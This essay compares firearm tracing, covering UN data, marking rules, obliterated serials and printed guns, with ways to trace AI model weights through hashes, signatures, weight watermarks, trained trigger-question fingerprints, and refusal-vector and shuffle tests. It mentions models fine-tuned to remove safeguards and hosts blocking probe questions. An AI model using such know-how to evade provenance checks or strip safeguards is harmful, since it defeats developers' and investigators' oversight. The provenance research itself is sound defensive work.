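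Even the countries that do report can leave out much of their data. Spain reported collecting no small arms in 2016 and 2017, although its police had announced in May 2017 that they had seized more than 10,000 weapons and other items. Mexico reported 87,328 seized or collected guns and no trace requests for the same two years, but ATF reported processing 13,452 requests for guns recovered in Mexico. *SDG16.4 and the collection of data on illicit arms flows*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives both examples. Such gaps make comparisons between countries nearly worthless, because a zero can mean either that a country traced nothing or that it didn't provide the figure.

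### Requests from outside government

Conflict Armament Research has published more about its tracing results than most governments have. From 2015 to 2019 it sent 3,087 trace requests to governments, manufacturers and other companies, and received 1,238 formal replies, or 40%. About 1,900 of these requests went to governments. Seven European states answered more than 95% of theirs, so the low average comes from the many countries that rarely or never reply.

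These requests differ from the one A sent about its rifle. Only states can make requests under the Instrument, so nobody was obliged to answer this organisation. Governments may well reply to each other more often. The organisation also asks about ammunition, vehicles and bomb components, which the Instrument does not cover.

Replies can also be useless, so at most 40% of requests gave the investigators information they could use. The organisation sorts replies by whether they give everything it asked for or more, enough to continue the trace, or nothing it can use. Most fell into the middle group, and about a quarter of these led to a new request to someone further along the supply chain.

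In 30% of the traces the organisation attempted, the records were unavailable because someone had destroyed them, the holder said they had expired, or the company or state that kept them no longer existed. This is likely with old weapons. Of the 2,578 documented weapons whose year of manufacture the organisation knew, 71% were more than 20 years old, the minimum period for which the Instrument requires export records to be kept, and 64% were more than 30 years old, the minimum for manufacturing records. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem for exports, because an old rifle may have last been lawfully exported recently, as the rifle in the van was in 2008. But a country could comply fully with the Instrument and still be unable to say where most of these guns went after they left the factory.

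### How the losses multiply

Most traces can fail even when no single step is very unreliable. The table below follows 100 seized guns. The first rate is the UN's estimate of the share that are potentially traceable. The other five rates are invented and chosen to give a result near the 23% calculated above, so the agreement is not evidence for them.

| Step | Share that gets through | Guns left of 100 |
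|---|---|---|
| The gun has a unique mark | 83% | 83 |
| Police identify it correctly | 90% | 75 |
| Somebody sends a request or searches the records | 80% | 60 |
| The holder of the records gives a useful answer | 70% | 42 |
| The records still exist and are complete | 70% | 29 |
| They lead to the point of diversion | 80% | 23 |

At least 70% of the guns get through each step, but 77 of the 100 are lost by the end. The final number is the product of all six rates:

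0.83 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.23.

The product also shows how much a government could gain by improving one step. If every gun had a perfect mark, the result would rise from 23 to 28. Raising the rate of useful answers from 70% to 90% would increase it slightly more, to 30. With perfect marking and a 90% rate at every later step, it would reach 59. Most of the technical work on tracing AI models is on better marks and fingerprints, but even if a mark never failed, tracing could still fail at any of the other five steps.

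Each rate in the calculation has to cover only the guns whose traces passed the earlier steps. A country that answers tracing requests promptly probably also keeps good records, so failures at the two steps would overlap. Multiplying an average reply rate by an average record-keeping rate from a different survey could therefore make tracing look less successful than it is.

### One shop near Milwaukee

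Tracing keeps guns from criminals only if somebody acts on the results, for example by inspecting a dealer or refusing an export licence. Two studies by Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University come closest to testing whether this happens.

In the late 1990s, one shop, Badger Outdoors, had sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police took from criminals soon after retail sale. In May 1999, after publicity about federal data ranking it first in the country for sales of guns later traced to crime, the shop announced that it would stop selling the small, cheap handguns known as Saturday night specials. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (2006), Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli compared guns recovered before and after the announcement. The flow of new guns from the shop to criminals fell by 76%, and the flow of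 new guns to criminals citywide fell by 44%.

The fall in the city's total matters more than the fall in Badger's sales, because criminals could have switched to another shop. If Badger had supplied 55% of the new crime guns and no other shop had gained the business it lost, a 76% fall in its sales to criminals would have reduced the city's total by 42%. The actual fall was about the same, so other shops do not seem to have replaced those sales. Criminals could still have turned to older or stolen guns, which the comparison of new guns would miss.

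In 2003 Congress restricted the release of trace data through the Tiahrt Amendment. Police could still trace guns for their investigations, but the public, researchers and people suing gun dealers lost access to most of the data. *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (2012), by Webster and three colleagues, looked at the same shop again. The number of its guns that reached criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled after the restriction.

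The two changes nearly cancel out. A 76% fall from 100 guns leaves 24, and tripling that gives 72. This comparison is rough because the two studies did not use exactly the same periods and measures, but the shop seems to have been careful only while the public could see its record.

I would not put it more strongly than that, for several reasons. Both studies concern one shop in one city, and it was an extreme case, so its numbers might have fallen somewhat anyway. The shop changed its stock in 1999 as well as facing bad publicity, and American cities were starting to sue the gun industry at about the same time. When Congress restricted trace data, it also loosened other rules on gun dealers, including by requiring the government to destroy records of approved background checks within a day. The studies measure guns that police recovered, which depends partly on how hard the police were looking,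 and they do not show that fewer people were shot.

The studies also compare public and secret trace data. ATF kept tracing guns after the data became secret in 2003, but diversion from the shop increased. If the results are right, tracing without publishing the data did little to restrain this dealer.

### Is tracing worth it when most traces fail?

No comparable study of another country, or of trafficking between countries, seems to exist. UNODC and UNODA state that the UN's indicator measures how efficiently countries combat trafficking, not how much trafficking there is, and SDG16 Now's *Target 16.4* notes the same limit. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues warn against reading a change in seizures as a change in illicit flows, because seizures also depend on police budgets and priorities. A government that doubled its rate of successful traces would therefore struggle to show that it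 had reduced trafficking, even if it had.

The effects may also be smaller abroad than in Milwaukee. By one UN estimate, the new small arms that people buy each year amount to only about 1% of those already in circulation. Armed groups can keep using old weapons for decades, and closing a leak at a factory or an army depot today does not affect the guns that have already leaked.

The best argument for tracing is that it can reveal a pattern even when most traces fail. Suppose that police seize 200 guns over several years and that 40 of them came from the same army depot. If police can trace 23% of the guns, they will probably trace about nine to that depot. That is enough to justify an inspection, which may stop losses of guns that nobody would have traced. Badger Outdoors came to public attention in much the same way, as individual traces accumulated.

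A single trace can also be enough to warn an exporter. If a rifle it sold to one country turns up with rebels in another, its licensing office learns that the buyer may not keep the weapons it buys, and can consider this before approving the next shipment. Conflict Armament Research considers this one of the main benefits of its trace requests, since a government may have no other way to learn that its exports were diverted. UNODC's *High-Level Virtual Launching Event of the Global Study on Firearms Trafficking 2020* (2020) describes trafficking as largely invisible until somebody uses the gun in another crime.

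The organisation also reports that several companies have acted against misuse of their products in response to its investigations, though it has an obvious interest in showing that tracing works. In its most detailed example, it found in 2017 that Islamic State fighters in Iraq had modified commercial drones to drop explosives. This is weak evidence for tracing, because the manufacturer had electronically blocked its drones from operating in Iraq and Syria before it received the trace request.

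Traces do not fail at random, which weakens the argument from patterns. They succeed where somebody kept good records and was willing to share them. A careful exporter will therefore appear often in the results, while an army that never counts its rifles will rarely appear, even though it may be losing more of them than anyone else. A licensing office that looked only at successful traces could end up punishing those who keep and share good records. It would do better to count unanswered requests too, and to treat a customer that never explains where its guns went as a risk.

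## What happens when marks are removed, parts are swapped or guns are printed?

Tracing depends on a gun having a number that police can read and a licensed maker that recorded it. Some traffickers remove the number. Plastic frames don't hold it well, owners of modular guns can replace the part that carries it, and people who make guns at home usually don't add one. The UN's new expert group discussed all of these problems in June 2026. There are workable but imperfect solutions for plastic and modular guns, and a UN expert meeting recommended several of them in 2015. Nobody has a tested solution for printed guns, and two US states plan to regulate the printers.

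### Removed serial numbers

Someone who removes a serial number may leave more evidence than they expect. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) covers 126 guns, mostly Kalashnikov-type rifles, that Conflict Armament Research documented over ten years in a state called only "Country X". Local actors had removed serial numbers, factory marks or both. Henwood recorded the type of tool used on each gun, which marks were missing and how completely, the direction of the toolmarks, and any further attempt at concealment.

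The guns fell into groups with similar damage. Henwood concludes that one workshop, or people following one person's instructions, probably removed the marks from many of the guns in each group. They apparently wanted to prevent tracing without reducing the guns' resale value, which presumably limits how much damage a seller will do. Henwood also judges that laboratories might be able to recover many of the marks if they had the guns, because the people who removed them knew little about forensic science. This judgement is not a count of recovered numbers. The study can't show how common removal is, since it covers only guns with missing marks in one country.

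Removing the marks can itself link guns found far apart. Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* describes two rifle models, one made in Iraq in 1987 and one in China in 2011, that investigators kept finding with obliterated marks in several West African countries and in Syria. Several rifles of each model had turned up in connection with terrorist attacks or counterterrorism operations. The investigators could not easily ask the factories about individual rifles, but they could follow the pattern of obliterated marks.

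Regulators try both to deter removal and to make it less effective. The Firearms Protocol already requires its parties to make removal a crime, and states discussed criminalisation at the June meeting, according to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript. They also discussed using stamping or another mechanical method to mark the serial number on the core part of the gun, and using lasers only for the other marks. Countries reported different practices on how deep a mark must be for a laboratory to recover it, so there is no agreed minimum. A newer method, magneto-optical imaging, can reveal some removed marks without damaging the gun as evidence.

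Part of a serial number may be enough to find a gun that somebody has reported lost or stolen. INTERPOL told the group that police can search its iARMS database with wildcards in place of unreadable characters, according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026). If the last two digits of C2766 were unreadable, there would be 100 possible serial numbers, and the maker, model and calibre would rule out most guns with those numbers.

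### Plastic frames

Nicolin, Domit and colleagues write in *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, a 2026 report for UNIDIR, that the governments that wrote the International Tracing Instrument in 2005 had metal guns in mind. Plastic frames are lighter and cheaper than metal ones and have become common, although barrels must still be metal to withstand the pressure. A mark made directly on plastic wears off and can be removed more easily than one on metal, and it may be impossible to recover. Some laboratories have made progress in recovering such marks, but few countries have access to the techniques.

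Most manufacturers, and perhaps all, have therefore stopped marking the plastic. Many put the number on a small metal plate embedded in the frame, as on the Glock 17 pistol. Removing the plate is supposed to destroy part of the frame, which would satisfy the Instrument's rule that the mark be on a part the gun can't work without. Whether it does depends heavily on the maker and model, and Nicolin and colleagues report several cases in which people removed the plate without critically damaging the gun. Others have left the plate in place and removed the number. Numbers on these plates may also be harder to recover than numbers on a solid metal frame, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

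Another method is to cut a window in the plastic to show a number on a metal part underneath, as on the SIG Sauer P320. If somebody removes this number, a laboratory has a better chance of recovering it. But the number belongs to an internal part instead of the frame, so an officer may not know which number on the gun is the main one, especially if the owner can swap that part.

Both methods also leave little room for an import mark. UN guidance allows the importer to mark the plastic where it will wear least, as long as the same mark is also on an essential metal part. National laws often require marks on metal, but the expert group has not yet agreed on a common rule for plastic guns.

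### Guns with interchangeable parts

A modular gun has a core part to which the owner can attach different barrels, stocks and other components, sometimes changing the calibre. Armies wanted such guns because soldiers could adapt them in the field and share spare parts. The civilian market has since grown, and many companies sell compatible parts for popular designs such as the AR-15 rifle.

Swapping parts breaks the link between a gun and its number. A rifle may leave the factory with the same number on several parts and later have three different ones. Police can trace all three only if somebody recorded each number and the database lets them search for it. Companies in different countries may also number different parts because their national laws differ. In the worst case that Nicolin and colleagues describe, criminals assemble a working gun entirely from unmarked parts made under different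 national laws.

Modular guns are also hard to recognise, since two examples of the same model can look quite different. Police often misidentify even ordinary guns. Nicolin and colleagues report an estimate that 20–40% of international trace requests identify the weapon incompletely or incorrectly, for instance because an officer has read the letter I as the number 1. The estimate is rough, since it seems to come from a single interview. If it is right, misidentification is a bigger problem than the earlier example of 100 seized guns implied. That example used a 90% success rate for identification. A rate of 60–80% would reduce its 23 successful traces to between 16 and 21, assuming that misidentified guns cannot be traced.

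The main proposal is to choose one part of each gun model as the primary marked part. Only its number would create a record in the national database. Experts at the earlier meeting in 2015 suggested putting "(1)" before this number and "(2)" and so on before the numbers of other parts. The country where a design originated could set a marking protocol with the original manufacturer, and every company making compatible parts would follow it.

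This would reduce confusion with little effort, but if the primary part is missing or has no number, the numbers on the other parts can't be used to trace the gun unless somebody recorded them too. Recording every part would create much more work for countries that already struggle to record whole guns. States disagreed in June about whether marks on secondary parts are useful and left the question for further technical talks.

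INTERPOL has made it possible to record and trace individual parts in iARMS. Clear photographs of the marks also help, because a specialist in the country receiving the request can correct a mistake before searching the records. Many of the experts' other suggestions also apply to other guns, not just modular ones. They thought countries could solve much of the problem by training people to identify guns and answering each other's requests promptly, as the Instrument already calls for.

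### Home-made guns and the Supreme Court

Marking rules depend on manufacturers having a licence they could lose, and people who make guns at home don't have one. Homemade guns range from crude pipe guns to guns assembled from kits or partly finished components. Others are made partly or wholly with a 3D printer, which builds objects from digital designs. The Liberator, a printed pistol from 2013, fired one shot at a time. Designs from the 2020s include semi-automatic guns, which often combine printed and metal parts.

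American police reported about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Part of this rise could reflect better reporting, and the federal figures do not show how many of the guns were printed. In California, police recovered 37% fewer of these "ghost guns" in 2025 than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Recoveries fell 17% during 2025 alone, but firearm homicides in the state also fell 19% that year, so that year's drop may simply reflect a decline in gun crime.

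The main federal response is a 2022 ATF rule that applies the Gun Control Act to kits and partly finished frames that a buyer can readily turn into a gun. Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that sellers need a federal licence and must put serial numbers on the products, check buyers' backgrounds and record sales. This restores a business with records as the starting point for a trace.

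Opponents argued that the Act did not cover such products. On March 26, 2025, in Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Act covers "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers", as the ABA Journal reports. SCOTUSblog notes that the justices did not have to decide which products the rule covers, because the challengers had asked them to reject all of it. A kit that takes special tools or expertise to complete might still fall outside the rule, and its seller could bring a narrower case.

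The ruling also does little about a person who makes a gun from a design file and raw material, because there may be no kit or kit seller to regulate. About a third of US states have gone further than the federal government by banning or regulating home-made guns without serial numbers.

### Blocking the printer

In May 2026, New York passed the first law aimed at 3D printers themselves. Printers sold in the state will have to compare each design with a library of gun parts and block close matches. The sales rule starts a year after the state issues technical standards, which must wait for a panel of experts, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. The earliest possible start is 2029, and it will be later if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready. The same budget package makes it a felony to manufacture a major gun component without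 a licence, City & State New York (2026) reported.

California followed on September 26 with a more tentative law (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). By July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must begin checking every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. The ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that. If ASTM published just before the cut-off of July 1, 2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032. If it published nothing by then, the department could stop checking, and the ban might never take effect.

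People who already own printers can keep using them, though the law has no general exception for selling a second-hand machine. The legislature also weakened the bill. Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns, but the final law does not.

There are good reasons to doubt that blocking will work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, considers the technology ready, but his company could profit from the mandates. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", even though his association supports both states' legislation. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. He estimates that the world has more than three million 3D printers, and some cost only a few hundred dollars.

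Stricter software would also block more harmless objects. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that a printer could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts. Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 90% of these but blocks 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 90 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. These rates are invented, but even much better software would have this problem because so few people print guns.

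The digital-rights group EFF also objects that New York's law has no safeguards against intrusive scanning of people's designs, and that established manufacturers could dominate the expert panel and use the standards to shut out competitors.

### Laws on design files

Some countries have made it a crime to distribute, download or possess design files for guns. California lets government lawyers sue people who knowingly distribute such files, with some exceptions. Its new printer law protects people who share the files only to develop or test blocking software.

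These laws are meant to apply before anyone has made a gun, unlike a ban on making them. Their weakness is that files are easy to copy. But Nicolin and colleagues found that people share designs and advice mostly on mainstream sites such as X and Reddit, and less on encrypted and dark-web services. Removing files from mainstream sites could therefore make them harder for casual users to find, even if it did not stop determined ones. The expert group discussed asking platforms to do this. Some states wanted to protect licensed activities and warned against diverting resources from the fight against ordinary trafficking.

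INTERPOL suggested that watermarks in design files and methods of tracking them may help investigators, but said both raise technical and legal questions. For now, it recommends tracing the conventional parts of hybrid guns. The barrel or slide may lead to a supplier even when the printed frame has no serial number.

### How far models resemble these guns

A gun with swapped parts and a merged AI model both have several origins. The gun's parts remain separate, so police can take it apart and trace each one, but averaging two models makes every weight a mixture of both. Unlike guns made from two companies' parts, which need not have a common origin, most merged models still contain an ancestor shared by the models that were combined. Investigators can look for that ancestor, though further changes may make it harder to recognise.

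Printed guns are closer to open-weight models because they spread as files that nobody can recall, and a file's user may have no contact with its maker. Regulators have responded by focusing on the websites that host the files and the machines that use them, which are similar to the chokepoints MacCarthy names for models.

Gun designs and model weights differ once somebody has the file. Someone with a gun design still has to make the gun, usually with some metal parts, and find ammunition. Police can then seize and examine each gun. Model weights are already the finished product and need only a computer to run. A gun design also has few uses besides making a gun, so banning possession of it affects few other people, whereas a similar ban on a popular open model would affect a huge number of lawful users.

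Controlling hardware may work better for the largest models than for guns, which people can print on a cheap machine, but it has no such advantage for smaller models. Regulation of printers has also been slow. New York passed its printer law thirteen years after the Liberator appeared, and no printer will have to comply until 2029 or later. A rule for open models that took as long would come many model generations too late.

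## How can model weights be marked or fingerprinted?

Investigators can recognise a weights file by its cryptographic hash, a watermark or a fingerprint, even though it has no metal frame to stamp as a gun does. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it matches only exact copies. Watermarks and fingerprints can still work after somebody has changed the weights. A developer adds a watermark and reads it with a secret key, while a fingerprint is something the model already has.

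### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. A website could block a particular file by comparing its hash with that of every upload, and would practically never confuse two files.

A hash does not show who published the file, so developers can add a digital signature. The developer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the signer lists the hash of every file in a model, including the weights and the settings needed to run them, and one signature covers the whole list. NVIDIA describes signing each version of a model this way.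 A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of the key signed them, but the signer may not have trained the model, since somebody could copy a model and sign it as their own.

Signatures help users confirm they have the genuine model. They do little against people who want to hide a model's origin, because the signature is a separate file that anyone can leave out. Hashes also miss derivatives, even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. Quantizing a model changes its hash, whereas a rifle keeps its serial number when its owner adjusts the sights.

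### Watermarks

Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of technique called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "watermark" for added signals and "fingerprint" for natural features, which investigators compare between models.

Many AI watermarks are in the text a model writes, not in the model. These methods slightly alter how the system picks each word, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text (*SEAL*, 2025). This suits a company that runs the model on its own computers. The user of an open model, however, controls the software that picks the words and can leave the pattern out, so Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, consider such watermarks inapplicable to open-weight models. A watermark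 for an open model therefore has to be in the weights.

Developers can mark a model's weights in several ways. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a basic weight watermark as one operation that writes a message into the weights and another that recovers it, so an investigator needs the suspect model's weights to read the message. With *GaussMark* (2025), the developer adds a long list of small random numbers to the weights and keeps the list as the key. The developer can then look for the mark in text the suspect model writes, using a statistical test of whether the text is related to the key.

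Developers can also train secret questions and answers into a model, as Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) do in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They take an ordinary-looking question and list the words the model might use to begin its answer. They set aside the most likely words, which together have a probability of about 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. The resulting answer makes sense but is unusual, and they fine-tune the model to produce it. A completely random answer would be more distinctive, but teaching it would do more damage to the model. They put 24,576 such pairs into a Llama model with eight billion weights without making it much worse. They call the pairs fingerprints, but by the distinction above the pairs are watermarks.

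To test a suspect service, the developer asks the questions and counts the expected answers. Suppose that it asks M questions, chose each answer from k candidates, and claims the model as its own if more than m answers match. The probability of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is then at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

With 100 questions, three candidate answers for each and a threshold of 60 matches, the probability that an unrelated model reaches the threshold by chance is less than one in a million. A dishonest host can block any question it learns about, so the developer should expect to use each question only once in public. This is one reason to embed thousands of questions in the model.

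Police would need the developer's help to read a watermark, as with the geometric symbols on some guns. Developers also have to add watermarks before release, because they cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Guns are different in this respect, since a state can mark an unmarked gun that it seizes. If a public model has no watermark, investigators have only hashes and fingerprints.

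### What access each method needs

| Method | What the developer does before release | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nothing | The suspect file and the original's hash |
| Signature | Signs the files | The files, the signature and the public key |
| Watermark read from the weights | Alters the weights | The suspect weights and the secret key |
| Secret questions | Trains them into the model | The questions and a way to ask them |
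| Fingerprint in the weights | Nothing | Both models' weights |
| Fingerprint in the activations | Nothing | A view of both models' internal numbers as they run |
| Fingerprint in behaviour | Nothing | Both models' answers, often with the likeliest alternatives |

Where the suspect model is determines which methods are practical. If somebody offers it for download, anyone can examine its weights. If a company only runs it as an online service, outsiders can ask it questions but would probably need a court order to see the weights. If a criminal runs it privately, investigators may have only some of its output until they seize the computer.

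### The shuffle test

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models come from separate random starts. A developer begins training a new model by setting its weights to random numbers. Fine-tuning begins from the parent's weights instead, so a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's random start.

The test relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer of a model. Each unit multiplies the layer's inputs by its own weights and passes on the result. The order is arbitrary, because swapping units 5 and 900 along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. But fine-tuning preserves the order, so unit 5 in the child is a slightly changed version of unit 5 in the parent.

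Suppose a tiny model has four hidden units with one weight each: 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. After fine-tuning, the weights are 0.8, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Adding up the squares of the four differences gives a distance of 0.03. Reversing the order of the original model's units raises the distance to 0.85. Four units have 24 possible orders, and the original order gives the smallest distance. If the second model had been trained from its own random start, all 24 orders would have been equally likely to give the smallest distance.

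Real models have far too many orders to try them all. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 hidden units in each of the relevant layers. The test therefore shuffles one model's units at random m times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the real pair) / (m + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a similarity as high as the real pair's, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If 499 of them do, p = 0.5, which is no evidence of a relationship. The count includes the real pair, so p can never be zero. A p of 0.001 means that models with separate random starts would produce a result this extreme about once in a thousand tests. It is not the probability that these two models are unrelated, which also depends on the other evidence.

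The p-value is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The random start treats all hidden units alike, so every order was equally likely at the beginning.
- Training also treats them alike. The usual methods do, but one that trained a unit faster because of its position would not.
- The two models have the same architecture, so each unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

The assumptions about random initialization and training have to hold for only one of the models, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model can test someone else's without trusting their account of it.

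Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the lowest p-value they could get was 0.01. They got that value when they compared Llama 2 with four of its descendants, including Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of words) after Llama 2. Comparisons with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. Earlier researchers had found that distance alone doesn't reliably show whether models are related, because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The shuffles probably solve this problem by showing how far apart the same two sets of weights would be by chance.

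Getting a much smaller p this way would take a huge number of shuffles, which a faster method avoids. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. In related models, most units pair with the unit of the same number. The pairing is random if the models are unrelated, and a standard formula gives the probability that a random pairing would look this orderly. The program does this for every layer and combines the results. Thirty-two layers with a p of 0.1 each would give a combined p of about one in 60 million. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the combined p was too small for the computer to store as an ordinary number.

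### Models of different shapes

The shuffle test misses a copied model whose units are in a different order, and it can't compare models with different numbers of units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* solves this using the hidden units found in many models, which have two parts called the gate and the up projection. The model multiplies the two parts' outputs unit by unit, so the gate of unit 5 has to stay with the up projection of unit 5.

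The program runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, once by how the gates respond and once by how the up projections respond. The two pairings should mostly match if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, and agree only by chance if they are unrelated.

The test also works when one model is smaller than the other. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test indicated which of the larger model's layers Meta had used. For models without gates, such as GPT-2, the program first trains a small gated network to imitate a layer of each model, then compares the imitations. The result is then no longer an exact p-value, though it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

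These tests show that two models are related but not how. Two models derived from the same parent match, just as a parent and child do, so an investigator needs release dates or other records to work out who copied whom. A distilled model counts as unrelated to its teacher if its training started from its own random weights. Some model names don't make clear where the starting weights came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek started it from the weights of a Qwen model, so comparing weights would connect it to Qwen but not to R1.

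### Comparing singular values

Spectral methods reduce each weight matrix, a table of weights, to a few numbers using its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Reordering the model's units reorders the matrix's rows or columns but leaves its singular values unchanged.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use only the gate matrices. Their method has four steps:

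1. For each layer, find the 128 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on that add up to 1.
2. Turn the shares into one number, f = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ). This is roughly the number of directions that matter in that layer.
3. Divide the layers into eight groups from first to last, and average f within each group.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' eight averages and square it.

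For a matrix with four singular values, f is 4 if each has a share of 25%. If one has a share of 70% and the others 10% each, f falls to about 2.6, because one direction dominates. The method reduces every model to eight numbers, so it can compare a model with 32 layers to one with 26.

In the main experiment, related models scored at least 0.97 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. However, because the correlation is squared, two models would also score highly if one's numbers fell wherever the other's rose, which would not be a sign of common descent. With only eight numbers per model, about one pair of models in twenty would score above 0.5 if the numbers were purely random.

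Two models can have a high spectral score even if nobody copied weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tracked how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer, and found that models of different sizes from the same series were more alike than models with independent origins. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also have closely matching singular values. Models in a series share a design and a training process, which apparently makes their weights similar. This similarity helps an investigator identify which company built a model, but makes copying harder to prove.

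### Refusals and other behaviour

Other fingerprints come from running the model. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the trace this training leaves inside a model as a fingerprint. Xu and Sheng run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. For each layer, they average the activations for each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the difference to a length of one. They then average the scaled differences over the middle layers. The result, called a refusal vector, is the direction in which the activations move when a request is harmful.

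The similarity of two refusal vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Quantized models scored about 0.97 or more with their originals, and merged models about 0.7. Unrelated models scored close to 0, as expected, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

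The method is weaker on models altered to stop them refusing requests, which are among the models that worry regulators most. The similarity score fell to about 0.5 for these models, presumably because the alteration targets the feature that the method measures, but this is still far above the score for unrelated models.

Calculating a refusal vector requires a model's activations, which in practice means having the weights. The model's answers alone are not enough, despite the paper's title. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic scheme that would let a company prove which fingerprint its secret model has without revealing the weights. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations, but applies a technique from brain imaging to find groups of units that become active together. It can compare models with different layer sizes and needs only about ten text samples.

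An investigator who can reach a model only through an online service has to rely on its answers. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models by giving each the same 250 short prompts, on subjects such as geography, history and code, and listing the 20 most likely next words for each prompt. The similarity for a prompt is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If two lists of five words share three, they contain seven distinct words, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The main version reads the lists from inside the model, but using the five most likely words in its output works about as well. Some overlap comes from words that are common everywhere, which *TokenPrint* estimates by also comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt.

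Behaviour depends on training data as well as ancestry. Pairs of models that shared no weights but had learned from identical data scored 0.48 on average, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents. Each of these averages comes from only three pairs, so more data could easily reverse their order. Pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. Similar answers could mean that two developers used the same data, that one distilled the other's model, or that one copied the other's weights. An investigator would probably need the weights to tell which.

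### Which model, but not whose copy

The police who found a rifle in a smuggler's van could trace it to one country's army because no other rifle had its serial number. If they had instead seized a computer with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on it, they could have identified the model immediately from its hash, and OpenAI could have confirmed that it published the file. But people have downloaded that model millions of times, and every copy is identical, so the police could not have traced theirs past the developer, as they can trace a rifle past its manufacturer.

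Other evidence, such as the computer's browsing history or a website's download logs, might show where this copy came from. Examining the weights cannot replace that evidence, which concerns the computer and its owner.

A modified version of a model can narrow an investigator's search. Suppose someone fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b to remove its safeguards, and 40 people download the result. The modified file has its own hash, so an investigator who finds a copy can look for those 40 people, anyone they shared it with, and the account that uploaded it. Lot numbers on ammunition narrow a search in the same way, although thousands of cartridges can share one.

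### A different mark for each recipient

A developer can put a different watermark into each copy of a model before sending it out, which can show whose copy leaked. An ordinary watermark proves only that a leaked model belongs to the developer. Training a separate version for each recipient would be expensive, so *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a system that assembles the marks from ready-made parts. The system is for models with a router, which sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts.

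Each recipient gets an eight-digit code such as 31020501, with six possible digits in each position. The developer trains 48 small sets of weight changes, one for each digit in each position. To make a recipient's copy, it adds the eight sets that match the recipient's code to the original weights, with no further training. The 48 sets allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different codes.

The developer reads the code by giving the model a secret trigger for each position. Each trigger makes the router favour a particular group of experts, which identifies the digit. The developer can observe the router directly if it has the leaked weights. Otherwise, it queries the model and looks for shifts in the probabilities of the next words.

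Other researchers have built similar systems. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives each user a separate key, and *EmbTracker* (2026) marks the copies held by organisations training a model together. In all of these systems, the developer knows who the recipients are.

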